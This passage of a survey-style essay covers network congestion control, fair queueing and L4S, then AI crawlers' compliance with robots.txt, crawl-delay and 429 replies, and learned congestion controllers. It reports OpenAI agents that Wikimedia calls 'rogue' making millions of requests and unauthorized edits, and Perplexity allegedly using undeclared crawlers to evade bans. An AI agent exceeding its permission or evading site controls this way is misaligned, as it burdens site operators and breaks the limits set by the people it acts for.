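### Shenker's selfish users

In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker had also studied what selfish users would do under different queue rules. Unlike the users in the TCP Game, these users care about delay as well as throughput. Each weighs a higher rate against a shorter queue in its own way, and adjusts its rate until no change would make it better off.

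Shenker compared first come, first served with a rule called Fair Share, which divides each user's traffic into slices of different priority. Suppose three users send at rates of 1, 3 and 7. Each user's first unit gets the highest priority. The next 2 units from each of the two heavier users come second, and the heaviest user's remaining 4 units get the lowest priority. A light user's delay therefore doesn't depend on how much the heavier users send.

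Shenker proved that selfish users under Fair Share have exactly one Nash equilibrium, which they can reach by simple trial and error. At that equilibrium, no user would prefer another's combination of rate and queue. A user is never worse off than if everyone else sent at that user's own rate. First come, first served guarantees none of this. Within a broad class of rules, essentially those under which one user's extra traffic never shortens another's queue, Fair Share is the only one with any of these properties.

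The following example uses Shenker's formulas. All users are alike, and each would give up 1% of the link's capacity to have one fewer packet waiting.

| Users | Load, first come, first served | Packets waiting | Load, Fair Share | Packets waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 26 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 98% | 61 | 90% | 9 |

Everyone sends too much under first come, first served, for the same reason as under the oblivious rules that Dutta and colleagues studied. Fair Share makes each user bear all the congestion that its own increase causes, so users settle on the load they would have chosen together. This outcome is efficient because the users are alike, and Shenker proved that no rule in the same class can guarantee efficiency for every mixture of preferences.

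Shenker thought this was better than making everyone cooperate, because a single compulsory algorithm would tie the network to old technology. But the proofs cover only one router, with packets arriving at random and one stream per user. Fair queueing follows the same general idea as Fair Share, but Shenker did not claim they are mathematically equivalent. He left networks of several routers largely unexplored, so the proofs don't address Floyd and Fall's objection about packets a later router drops.

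### Senders that stop restraining themselves

McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren, at the University of California, San Diego, studied that objection in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*. They asked what would happen if senders ignored congestion and left routers to enforce fairness. They assumed that every router divides the capacity of its links by max-min fairness and drops excess packets at once, so no queues form. They also assumed that senders use erasure codes, so every packet that arrives is useful.

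Under these conditions, a sender that exceeds its share gains nothing, but it can still waste capacity. Suppose two senders each put 20 units into a shared link with a capacity of 20, and the router lets 10 units from each through. The first sender's 10 units all reach their destination. After the shared link, the second sender's traffic must cross a link with a capacity of 2, so the next router drops 8 of its 10 units. If the second sender had sent only 2 units, the first could have delivered 18.

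McCullough and colleagues call these 8 wasted units "zombie packets". They use the term only for late drops that displaced useful traffic. If the first sender's last link had a capacity of only 5, that sender couldn't have used the extra room, so the late drops would have done no harm.

The simulations ran unrestrained senders on maps of two real backbones, the European research network GEANT2 and the commercial carrier Level 3. They also included senders that hold their rate to 20% above the rate at which data arrives. The figures are total useful traffic in Gbit/s.

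| Backbone | Ideal max-min shares | Unrestrained senders | Senders 20% above delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEANT2 | 192 | 162 | 186 |
| Level 3 | 266 | 228 | 263 |

Unrestrained senders achieved about 85% of the ideal. On GEANT2, routers beyond the first dropped about 1,675 Gbit/s, but only 31 Gbit/s of that had displaced useful traffic. In tests on artificial networks, the waste nearly disappeared when a few sources sent most of the traffic, because the bottleneck was those sources' own access lines and the excess never entered the rest of the network. Waste was highest where flows shared a link midway but had very different limits further along their paths.

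McCullough and colleagues call the milder senders self-interested because a sender with several flows can use the capacity it saves on one flow for another. In the backbone simulations, however, each sender had only one flow and so gained nothing by slowing down. The 97–99% these senders achieved therefore came from a voluntary throttle, although a much looser one than AIMD.

Bonald and colleagues found no loss of efficiency when routers drop packets fairly, but they measured how much demand a network can sustain as transfers start and finish. The San Diego simulations instead use fixed sets of flows and compare what each flow gets with its ideal share. They also cover only one provider's network at a time, and only the case where every router enforces fairness.

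### What counts as one user, and who pays

Keeping a separate queue for each flow requires memory and extra work for each packet. Floyd and Fall expected this to become a larger problem as links got faster and carried more short flows at once. A home router can manage the queues in software because it handles fairly few flows. Faster routers can use lighter methods such as CHOKe or approximate fair dropping. McCullough and colleagues say that approximate fair dropping needs no record for each flow and was due to appear in Cisco's next routers.

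Deciding who should get a share is harder. If the router divides capacity by flow, a browser with six connections still gets six shares. McCullough and colleagues treat all traffic between two computers as one flow, so extra connections to the same server don't gain a larger share. But a BitTorrent user uploading to 50 people would still get 50 shares. Dividing capacity among customers matches what people pay for, but a router that identifies customers by address can't distinguish those who share an address. CAKE, another rule for home lines, is designed to divide capacity fairly between computers and between each computer's flows.

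Encryption can hide the information a router needs to tell flows apart. QUIC encrypts its acknowledgements but leaves addresses and port numbers visible, so a router can still separate its flows. A virtual private network (VPN) puts all of a user's traffic into one encrypted stream. If a VPN carrying ten downloads competes with ten ordinary downloads, a router with per-flow queues gives the VPN one eleventh of the link instead of half. A phone call inside the VPN also has to wait behind that user's downloads. Floyd and Fall had already warned that encryption would make flows harder to identify.

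Fair queueing works only at the bottleneck, so whoever owns the equipment there has to install it. For uploads, that may be the customer's own router. For downloads, the queue usually forms at the provider's end of the line. A household can move the queue into its own router by limiting downloads to, say, 95 Mbit/s on a 100 Mbit/s line, but it loses 5% of its speed. CAKE includes a limiter for this purpose. Otherwise the provider has to pay for fair queueing, while its customers get most of the benefit. Unlike ConEx, fair queueing helps the first customer who gets it, without any change to senders elsewhere.

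### L4S and the question of policing

L4S (Low Latency, Low Loss and Scalable Throughput) needs only two queues, one for ordinary traffic and one for senders that promise to react quickly to congestion. A sender requests the second, low-delay queue by setting the packet's ECN field to a value that the IETF freed when it retired the ECN nonce. The router marks packets in this queue once they have waited about a millisecond. The sender reduces its rate in proportion to the fraction of packets marked, so it can make small, frequent corrections instead of halving its window.

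Because L4S senders react less to each mark, the router has to signal them more often than it signals ordinary senders. Under the usual setting, if it marks 20% of L4S packets, it drops or marks (20%/2)², or 1%, of ordinary ones. By the Mathis formula, an ordinary sender with 1% loss has a window of about 12 packets. An L4S sender's window is roughly 2 divided by the fraction marked, or 10 packets, so the two get similar rates if their RTTs are equal.

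This balance depends on L4S senders behaving as promised, and engineers in the IETF disagreed about whether the router should check that they do. RFC 9330, which describes the architecture, points out that ordinary traffic also relies on self-restraint. A sender that transmits in large bursts also increases its own delay. The RFC leaves open whether L4S users will need protection from each other's bursts.

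Critics thought this relied too much on trust for such a short queue. On a 50 Mbit/s line, a burst of 100 full packets adds 24 milliseconds of delay to a queue meant to add about one millisecond. They also worried about older routers that mark both kinds of traffic in a single queue. If such a router marks 1% of all packets, the same formulas give an L4S flow a window of 200 packets and a standard flow a window of 12. The L4S rules therefore require operators or senders to monitor for such routers.

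The cable industry's version of L4S includes a compromise called queue protection. It scores each flow by how much queueing it causes and moves packets from the flows with the highest scores into the ordinary queue. This is close to what Floyd and Fall proposed, because the router leaves most senders to control their own rates and acts only against those that cause trouble.

Comcast announced its L4S service in January 2025. It named Atlanta, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco among the first cities, and Apple's FaceTime, Nvidia's cloud gaming service and many games on Valve's Steam among the first applications. Developers can choose whether to mark their traffic, at no extra charge, according to PPC Land's *Comcast launches ultra low latency internet across major US cities*. Comcast's Jason Livingood told Telecompetitor that nobody is worse off because low-latency traffic "shares the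 same bandwidth and priority of regular traffic".

*Dual Queue Low Latency Networking Update* (Nafshi, 2026), a set of slides for the IETF, reports that by March 2026 Comcast had enabled the service in more than 10 million homes with about 360 million devices. Cloud gaming was the largest use, followed by real-time communication. These figures are weak evidence on policing, because Comcast was still improving its internal measurements and the launch applications came from large companies that would be easy to identify if they misbehaved.

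### How often flows compete

Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) propose in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* that flows now rarely compete for the same link. For two congestion control algorithms (CCAs) to compete, their flows must share a queue at a bottleneck and last long enough to react to each other. If this combination is as rare as they think, both fair queueing and polite algorithms matter less than this history suggests.

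They give several reasons. Many providers upgrade the links between networks to keep average use below 60–70%. Providers also limit customers to the speeds they pay for, and often keep each customer's traffic separate. Most flows finish before congestion control has much effect. Video accounts for most of the data, and even cloud gaming at the highest quality uses only 20–30 Mbit/s, less than many home lines can carry.

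Brown and colleagues looked for competition directly in 9,894 speed tests from June 2023, published by the measurement project M-Lab. They searched for sudden changes in a flow's rate, which might mean that another flow had started or stopped. They excluded 5,761 tests with too little data, 4,008 in which the application or receiver had limited the rate, and 90 that they classified as cellular. That left 35 flows, fewer than 1% of those with enough data, and most of these had few changes in rate.

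The filters probably removed some tests that faced real competition. A test counted as limited by the application even if that lasted only a moment. A test counted as cellular if its RTT varied by at least 100 milliseconds, but a second download filling a home modem's buffer would cause the same variation. People who run a speed test may also pause their other downloads first. Brown and colleagues say that this data can't settle the question. They propose a probe that varies its own rate and checks whether other traffic responds, but they had tried it only on an emulated link.

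The other measurements they cite are mixed. Dhamdhere and colleagues found no widespread, lasting congestion between US access providers and the networks directly connected to them. Araújo and colleagues found that the application, host or receiver limited the rate of more than 60% of traffic. The network may have limited the rest, up to 40%, which is a large share if competition is supposed to be rare. Chen and colleagues found that on very slow links, some flows could get almost no bandwidth for about 20 seconds at a time. Brown and colleagues also accept that long transfers such as software updates can compete on a home line.

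On this evidence, providers' limits and ample capacity probably determine most flows' rates on well-provisioned networks, but that doesn't mean they are also what prevents congestion collapse. Brown and colleagues don't claim that they are, and point out that short flows can overload a link without the flows' congestion control algorithms ever interacting.

Spare capacity also depends partly on senders' restraint. Suppose 100 servers can each send at 1 Gbit/s, each to a customer with a 50 Mbit/s line. If the servers respond to loss, they use about 5 Gbit/s of a 100 Gbit/s link between their network and the customers' provider. If they ignore it, they fill the link, and the provider discards 95% of the traffic at the customers' lines. Per-customer limits would still divide the last hop correctly, but they apply only after the traffic has crossed the link. Fair queueing on the link would protect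 other flows' shares, but the servers would still waste most of their own.

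## AI crawlers and websites' requests to slow down

TCP limits how fast a server sends a page, but not how many pages a visitor may request. A program that requests thousands of pages can overload a website even if every connection follows AIMD, because the server may have to search a database or assemble each page before it sends anything. Website owners therefore have separate throttles for crawlers, programs that follow links and download pages automatically. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s, and AI companies now run them to collect training data and find material for chatbots' answers.

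### Three ways to ask

The oldest of these throttles is robots.txt, a text file that Martijn Koster proposed in 1994. A site's owner uses it to tell all crawlers, or particular ones, which addresses they may visit. Many owners add a crawl-delay line to ask crawlers to wait a set number of seconds between pages. A server can also refuse a request with status code 429, "Too Many Requests". Under the IETF definition, that reply may include a Retry-After header with the time the client should wait.

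The IETF made robots.txt a proposed standard in RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). The RFC describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and that "are not a form of access authorization". An IETF draft from three months earlier had the stronger phrase "expected to obey".

RFC 9309 uses "MUST" for many details. A crawler must find the rules for its own name and obey them, and it should not rely on a copy of robots.txt for more than 24 hours. But these requirements matter only to developers who have decided to follow the standard. The standard doesn't include Crawl-delay. It says a crawler "MAY" interpret extra lines, so one that ignores a 30-second delay still complies fully.

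One rule does resemble congestion control. If a server error (status codes 500 to 599) prevents a crawler from reading robots.txt, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, so an overloaded server can stop compliant crawlers by failing. Codes from 400 to 499 count as "unavailable", which allows a crawler to visit everything. Oddly, that range includes 429 ("Too Many Requests"), so under a literal reading, a crawler may continue when a server answers its request for robots.txt with 429.

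### Why these signals are easier to ignore than packet loss

A TCP sender that doesn't slow down after losing a packet still has to resend it, but a crawler that ignores a website's crawl-delay gets all the pages it wanted, and sooner. With a 30-second delay, a crawler can download 2,880 pages a day, so a site with 100,000 pages takes about five weeks. At ten pages a second, the same site takes less than three hours.

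Crawl-delay also doesn't reflect the site's current load. The number in the file is the same on a quiet night as during an outage, and doesn't change when more crawlers arrive. Three hundred crawlers that each wait 30 seconds between requests will request ten pages a second in total. Routers, by contrast, drop more packets as more flows compete.

A 429 reply is closer to packet loss, because the crawler doesn't get the page. But the crawler can resend the request with very little work, and the server has to handle each new request, even if only to refuse it.

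Search companies had another reason for restraint, since website owners who felt abused could ban their crawlers. Owners who allowed the crawlers got visitors in return, but AI companies send far fewer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 showing that Google crawled about 14 pages for each visitor it referred, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. *terms.txt* (2026) describes a Pew study of 900 American adults, who clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on only 1% of the visits where a summary appeared.

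### What crawlers did when the rules changed

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots obey robots.txt by changing the file on a busy Duke University website. The site used four versions for two weeks each: its ordinary file, one with a 30-second crawl-delay, one that allowed most bots into only one section, and one that banned most bots entirely. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly search eng
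 crawlers.

The researchers measured compliance with the delay as the share of gaps between a bot's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two versions of the file, they measured the share of a bot's requests that were for permitted addresses. The file itself was always permitted, so a bot that fetched only the file and then obeyed the ban scored 100%.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
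|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search-optimisation crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Browsers run without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average for all nine types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply most with the crawl-delay and least with a total ban. However, many bots were already leaving long gaps between requests before they were asked to. The pattern is different in the appendix's statistical tests, which compare each bot with its own earlier behaviour. Of the 27 bots listed there, twelve responded significantly to the total ban, but only six left long gaps significantly more often once the delay was in place. Two of those six are general programming tools that anyone can use, and a third, BrightEdge's crawler, never downloaded the file containing the delay.

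The results for individual AI bots are also very uneven.

| Bot | Company | Promised to obey, according to the study | Long gaps under the delay | Change from before | Compliance with total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | yes | 63% | more | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | yes | 91% | fewer | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | yes | 48% | none clear | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | yes | 97% | none clear | 100% |
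| Applebot | Apple | yes | 84% | none clear | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | no | 93% | none clear | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | no | 40% | slightly fewer | 3% |

ClaudeBot and Amazonbot obeyed the ban completely but showed no clear response to the delay. Their developers may have implemented only the standard, which doesn't include crawl-delay. This would be a problem for site owners who want to be crawled slowly, because the most effective signal keeps the crawler out altogether.

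The study covers one university's site and identifies bots by the names they give. Anyone can use a false name, and the researchers found signs of this for 18 bots, though usually in only a few requests. New rules may also take time to reach a crawler, because fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked robots.txt at least once a week.

### What operators say about the load

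In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, that 65% of its most expensive traffic came from bots. In slides presented that July, the Foundation said its bandwidth had grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots.

Bots accounted for only about 35% of page views, so a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive. People mostly read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in caching centres around the world. Crawlers also request rarely read pages, which have to come from Wikimedia's main data centres.

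Even counting the bots is difficult. heise online reports that the Wikimedia Foundation recorded a rise in visitors in May and June 2025, then improved its detection and attributed much of the increase to bots that had looked like people.

Smaller operators have reported similar trouble. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, wrote in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month, costing more than $5,000 in bandwidth. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a 2025 report from New York University's Engelberg Center, surveyed museums, libraries and other cultural institutions. Of 43 respondents, 39 had seen traffic increase recently, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer, as the report acknowledges.

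The newest case involves agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (5 October 2026) describes millions of requests to Wikimedia's public interfaces from agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated. The agents also crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from Wikimedia's database of facts. The foundation says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May 2026.

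Wikimedia does not claim that OpenAI intended any of this. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), OpenAI admits that its agents behaved unpredictably. This differs from a company choosing to ignore crawl-delay. A published crawler policy offers little protection if the company's agents can start crawling without anyone at the company deciding they should.

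### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, whose chatbot answers questions from web pages, of using undeclared crawlers to get around websites' bans. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, each with a robots.txt file that banned all bots. When its staff asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers included details from their pages. Cloudflare also said Perplexity sent millions of requests a day without the names of its declared bots. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the traffic.

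Perplexity denied crawling the sites. It said its assistant had fetched a page to answer a person's question about it, much as a browser would. It also said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from an independent cloud browser service for Perplexity's.

Cloudflare's experiment fits Perplexity's description fairly well, because someone asked about each site. The experiment shows that the ban did not stop the fetch, but it does not show that Perplexity was collecting pages before anyone asked for them. The disagreement over the millions of requests is harder to judge from outside, since it depends on each company's private records. But Perplexity's argument does not explain why a fetch for a user should go unidentified. A fetcher acting for a person can still identify itself, which lets the site's owner decide how to treat it.

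RFC 9309 doesn't settle whether an AI assistant that opens one page at a user's request is a crawler. It defines crawlers as "automated clients" and gives the example of search engines that follow links from page to page. The assistant is automated, but otherwise resembles a browser, which the RFC mentions separately.

There is a reasonable case for treating an assistant that fetches pages to answer a person's question as a browser, since the person could have opened the pages anyway and people ask only so many questions. The comparison weakens when one question causes many requests. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement by Sayyid-Ali and colleagues in which a single question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. Assistants may also keep a page and use it to answer other people, which a personal browser does not do. When a server is short of capacity, it hardly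 matters whether a person asked for the page. A 429 reply applies to every kind of client, whether or not robots.txt should cover these fetches.

AI companies have different policies on whether fetchers acting for a user follow robots.txt. In late 2026 OpenAI stated in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person initiates its requests. Anthropic stated that its bots respect robots.txt and made no exception for requests from users. xAI did not address the question in its documentation. Google and Perplexity both wrote in their 2025 documentation that such fetchers generally ignore the file.

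OpenAI's position seems to have changed. ChatGPT-User obeyed the total ban at Duke in early 2025. That summer, Cloudflare repeated its Perplexity experiment with ChatGPT, which read the ban and stopped. OpenAI could reverse this for all its users at once, much as one release of Berkeley Unix gave every user the TCP throttle.

### How assistants' fetchers behaved in late 2026

Chen and colleagues tested these fetchers between September and November 2026. They put pages containing unique codes on two websites of their own, asked AI services about the pages, and matched the answers to the requests in their server logs. The main tests used the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

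Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt, and it made 99.9% of its page requests within an hour of doing so. The file on both sites allowed everything, so the test shows which fetchers request the file but not whether they would obey a ban.

The researchers also made the server return errors and counted the requests that followed a single question.

| Server's response | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
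|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server error (500) | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Page forbidden or missing (403, 404) | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirects, number followed | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question even when nothing was wrong. Its requests did not identify xAI, so a website owner would have trouble applying a limit to the company as a whole.

When a 429 or 503 ("Service Unavailable") reply included a ten-second Retry-After header, none of the three fetchers waited the requested time and then retried. OpenAI's retried too early after the 503 and did not retry after the 429. Anthropic's did not retry after either reply. xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests.

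Giving up after one refusal is hardly aggressive, though, and some fetchers stayed away far longer than ten seconds. After a failed fetch, OpenAI's service did not request the page again for about 25 minutes, even when somebody asked about it. Anthropic's did not request it again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. Such long waits protect a struggling server, but they also keep the page out of answers long after the owner has fixed the problem.

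Stored copies reduce the load in the same way. OpenAI's service reused a page across customers for about half an hour, and the other two reused pages for a day or more. If a thousand people ask about the same article within half an hour, its publisher may receive only one request from OpenAI. Storing pages saves the companies money, so this restraint doesn't depend on goodwill. It helps less with pages that few people ask about, which are also the more expensive ones for Wikimedia to serve.

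### From requests to enforcement

Website owners increasingly tell AI crawlers to stay out instead of asking them to slow down. According to *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023, but by April 2024 they covered more than 5% of the text in the training collections studied and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

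Crawlers can still ignore these bans, so many owners now have their servers or their service provider refuse the crawlers' requests. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global Internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Over the next six months, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web*, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. These figures don't measure how much load the blocking removed, but Read the Docs found in 2024 that blocking AI crawlers cut the bandwidth for its downloadable files by about 75%.

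Blocking by name works only on crawlers that give their real names. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a fingerprinting system for identifying an agent's operator. Signed identity is a cleaner solution. The crawler's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. Nobody else can then use the crawler's name. Cloudflare has a version called Web Bot Auth, and an IETF working group is drafting a standard.

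A signature proves who sent a request, but it does not limit the sender's rate. It is also optional, like the ECN nonce, a check on receivers' honesty that a cheat could decline. Signing helps an honest crawler prove that it deserves access, but a dishonest one can leave its requests unsigned. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either, so a website owner who wants to stop unsigned bots still has to test visitors who may be people.

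A proof-of-work page is one such test. The server sends the browser a random string, and a script on the page tries one number after another until the string and the number together produce a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, that starts with enough zeros. The server can check the answer with one calculation, after which it lets the browser in and usually doesn't repeat the test for some time. The test is meant to require little computation from someone reading a few pages but a lot from a program that downloads millions.

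If the hash has to start with four zeros in hexadecimal, finding one takes about 65,000 attempts on average. A phone that makes 100,000 attempts a second needs about two thirds of a second, while a server that makes 10 million needs less than a hundredth. A fifth zero multiplies the work by 16, so the phone's owner would wait over ten seconds and the server would still finish in about a tenth of a second. People with old phones therefore wait the longest, and a site can't raise the difficulty very far before they leave.

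In practice, a proof-of-work page may block more crawlers by requiring them to run a script than by the amount of computation it requires. Chen and colleagues saw no sign that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI ran scripts on a page. A proof-of-work page would therefore shut out all three, including the one that reads robots.txt. It would also shut out people who have turned scripts off, and useful bots such as those that archive the web.

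The best-known figure on its effect comes from GNOME, which develops a desktop for Linux. In March 2025, one of the project's administrators reported that only about 3% of 81,000 requests had passed the test over two and a half hours. Most of the rest were probably bots, but the count would also include people who gave up or whose browsers failed the test.

Wikimedia has taken a less intrusive approach and set new rate limits on its programming interfaces. It expects few of its volunteers to notice, but concedes that some of their faster tools may hit the limits. The Wikimedia Foundation tells developers of those tools to apply for bot status, move to its own hosting service or use its service for high-volume customers, so some volunteers may now need permission to keep running harmless scripts they wrote years ago.

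A site owner who bans a crawler to keep a site out of training data may also remove it from search results, because more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, according to *terms.txt*. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and found that the reputable ones restricted AI crawlers much more. A company that obeys robots.txt therefore gets a less reliable selection of news than one that doesn't, which gives AI companies another reason to ignore robots.txt.

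## Controllers that learn, and language models that share a resource

A crawl-delay and TCP's halving of its window are both rules that a developer wrote. Some newer systems set their rate without a fixed rule. A learned controller learns its behaviour by trial and error, and a language model decides how to act from written instructions. How much of a shared resource such a system leaves for others depends on what its developers rewarded in training or asked for in the prompt.

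### A reward that leaves out everyone else

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting the program to raise its score. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) introduced Aurora, a sender trained this way. At short intervals, a small neural network raises or lowers Aurora's sending rate by up to 2.5%. Its inputs cover the last ten intervals and describe how delay is changing, how it compares with the lowest so far, and how many packets Aurora sent for each one acknowledged.

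The reward for each interval was

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as the fraction of packets that went unacknowledged. Ten more packets a second are therefore worth as much as 100 milliseconds of delay or five percentage points of loss.

All three terms describe the sender's own traffic, so the reward is the same whether extra throughput comes from idle capacity or from somebody else's share. Suppose a link that carries 500 packets a second is exactly full, with our sender at 200 and its rivals at 300. If our sender doubles its rate and the rivals don't react, the router drops two sevenths of all packets. Our sender now delivers 286 packets a second, up from 200, which adds 857 points to its reward. The packet loss subtracts 571, and the delay from filling a 100-packet queue subtracts another 200. Our sender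 ends up 86 points ahead, while its rivals have fallen from 300 packets a second to 214. Leaving delay aside, overloading a full link raises the sender's reward whenever the rivals together send more than 200 packets a second. The gain is larger if they back off, as TCP does.

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated links with no other senders. It did well in tests that also had only one sender. On a link whose capacity changed every five seconds, it nearly matched BBR's throughput with much less delay. But they acknowledged that it would probably be unfair in some settings. They also warned that an Aurora trained alongside TCP might learn to cause occasional packet loss to make TCP back off. Nobody would have to program this behavior, because the reward already favors it.

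Training two senders together doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) reports doing so with Aurora in a simulated data centre, where the two flows never reached a stable equilibrium. Each sender has to learn in a network that keeps changing because the other is learning too.

### Other controllers on a shared link

Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, tested four other designs against CUBIC and BBR version 3. Orca runs CUBIC but periodically resets its window using a trained neural network. Sage was trained on recordings of existing algorithms. Astraea's developers trained several senders together and included fairness in the reward. Vivace isn't trained in advance and instead tries different sending rates while it runs. Mazilu and colleagues left out Aurora, which had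 performed badly in their earlier study, particularly when flows competed.

The experiments ran the actual software over an emulated 100 Mbit/s link with a drop-tail queue, five times each. In the main fairness test, a second flow joined one that had been running for a while. When the buffer held one bandwidth-delay product (BDP), one Orca flow consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other, which puts Jain's index below the 0.9 of a two-to-one split. Two ordinary CUBIC flows shared the link much more evenly, so the learned layer had made CUBIC less fair.

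Astraea did best, giving its flows nearly equal shares even when their RTTs differed, a case in which CUBIC is known to be unfair. But its developers trained it on RTTs of 10 to 140 milliseconds, and the shares became less equal when both flows had RTTs of 160 milliseconds or more. Putting fairness into the reward worked, but mainly under conditions like those in training.

The results were less consistent when each controller shared the link with one CUBIC flow.

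| Controller | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | Orca takes most of the link | usually uneven, in CUBIC's favour |
| Sage | Sage usually gets more, with large variation | CUBIC takes most of the link |
| Astraea | fairly even on most paths | CUBIC takes most, or nearly all, of the link |
| Vivace | CUBIC gets more | CUBIC gets more |

Astraea's reward penalises delay, so like LEDBAT it gives way only when the buffer is deep enough for CUBIC to cause much delay. When Mazilu and colleagues added more CUBIC flows to a link with a shallow buffer, one Astraea flow got at least ten times as much bandwidth as the average CUBIC flow, and one Orca flow got close to a hundred times as much. Astraea had been trained to share fairly with other Astraea flows, and this did not carry over to CUBIC flows.

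Mazilu and colleagues also could not reproduce the extremely even sharing that Astraea's developers had reported. The developers' published configuration files switched on fair queueing at the test link, so the router may have been equalising the flows, which can make almost any sender look restrained. This is an easy mistake to make, but Mazilu and colleagues can't be certain that it explains the difference.

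### Trying to teach Aurora to share

In *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report, Mbrice and Liu (2026) asked whether small changes in training could make Aurora fairer. They rebuilt Aurora in a simple Python simulator and trained three kinds of modified version. They penalized the first for exceeding its estimated fair share. They gave the second two extra inputs, an estimate of the number of competing flows and its own fraction of the link's capacity. For the third, they increased the penalty for packet loss.

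Each version then shared a link with an unmodified Aurora flow, which joined after the first 50 of 400 intervals. The figures are averages over 50 runs.

| First flow | Jain's index | First flow, Mbit/s | Second flow, Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Aurora | 0.90 | – | – |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.81 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 2 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 5 | 0.64 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
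| Extra inputs | 0.86 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Loss penalty × 4 | 0.87 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss penalty × 8 | 0.83 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Mbrice and Liu conclude that a moderate fair-share penalty gives the best fairness, but two unmodified flows scored higher than any pair with a modified one. When three or four flows shared the link, the version with extra inputs scored slightly higher than unmodified Aurora (0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.92). They trained each version only once, so small differences in scores, including this one, may be chance.

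The strongest fair-share penalty, which was meant to encourage restraint, had the worst result. Mbrice and Liu suspect that the sender trained with it learned to grab capacity at the start, when it had the link to itself and incurred no penalty, and then held on to it.

Against a CUBIC flow, unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times CUBIC's throughput. The version with the moderate fair-share penalty got 13 times as much, and the one with four times the loss penalty got 5.2 times as much. These ratios exaggerate how much throughput CUBIC lost to Aurora. Mbrice and Liu also measured harm, which Ware and colleagues proposed as a test for new algorithms, and found that CUBIC lost on average 24%, 33% and 12%, respectively, of the throughput it had alone. CUBIC must therefore have reached only about half a megabit per second even when alone on the link, probably because the simulated links could lose up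 to 5% of packets at random. By both measures, the version that had learned to leave room for another Aurora flow harmed CUBIC most.

### Senders with different goals

A reward can produce restraint indirectly if the sender dislikes delay. Thaker, Zaharia and Hashimoto (2021), in *Don't Hate the Player, Hate the Game*, analysed what happens when senders that dislike delay to different degrees meet on one link. If a sender transmits at rate x, the link's capacity is C and the total load is B, the sender's utility on an overloaded link is

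C × x/B − α × x × ((B − C)/C)².

The first term is the capacity the sender gets. The second is a penalty for queueing delay, (B − C)/C, and α is the sender's sensitivity to it. When the queue is long, a sender with a high α may lose more from delay than it gains from each packet, in which case its best choice is to send nothing.

Thaker and colleagues call a Nash equilibrium safe if every sender gets more than zero. To find a sufficient condition, they imagine that all senders are as tolerant of delay as the most tolerant one. This gives the largest total load that could occur, B_max. Every sender gets something if the highest α is below

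C³ / (B_max × (B_max − C)²).

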